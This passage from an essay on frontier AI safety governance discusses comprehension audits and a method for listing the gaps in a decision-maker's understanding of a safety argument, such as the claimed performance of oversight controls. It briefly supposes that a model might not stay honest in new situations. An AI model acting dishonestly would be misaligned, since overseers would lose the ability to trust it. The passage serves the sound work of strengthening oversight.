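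Comprehension audits only partly avoid this problem. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect a team to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. This is fair to the team, but a safety claim may depend on that explanation. A team could describe its experiment perfectly and pass the audit, yet have no good reason to believe the model will stay honest in new situations.

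*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers a way to expose such gaps. A decision-maker lists the parts of a safety argument that they do not fully understand and notes whether the decision depends on each. In one completed example, the decision depends on the claimed performance of the oversight controls, but the decision-maker understands only what part that claim plays in the argument. The decision-maker can then close the gap, defer to someone else with good reason, or not decide. The same example includes a warning that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

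Overseers could fill in such a list for each important study, and auditors could question them about the entries they marked as fully understood. The company would also need to decide in advance what to do when nobody can close a gap and there is no one they can reasonably defer to. Aviation and nuclear power offer little guidance on this, because their examiners know what a good response looks like before the test begins.
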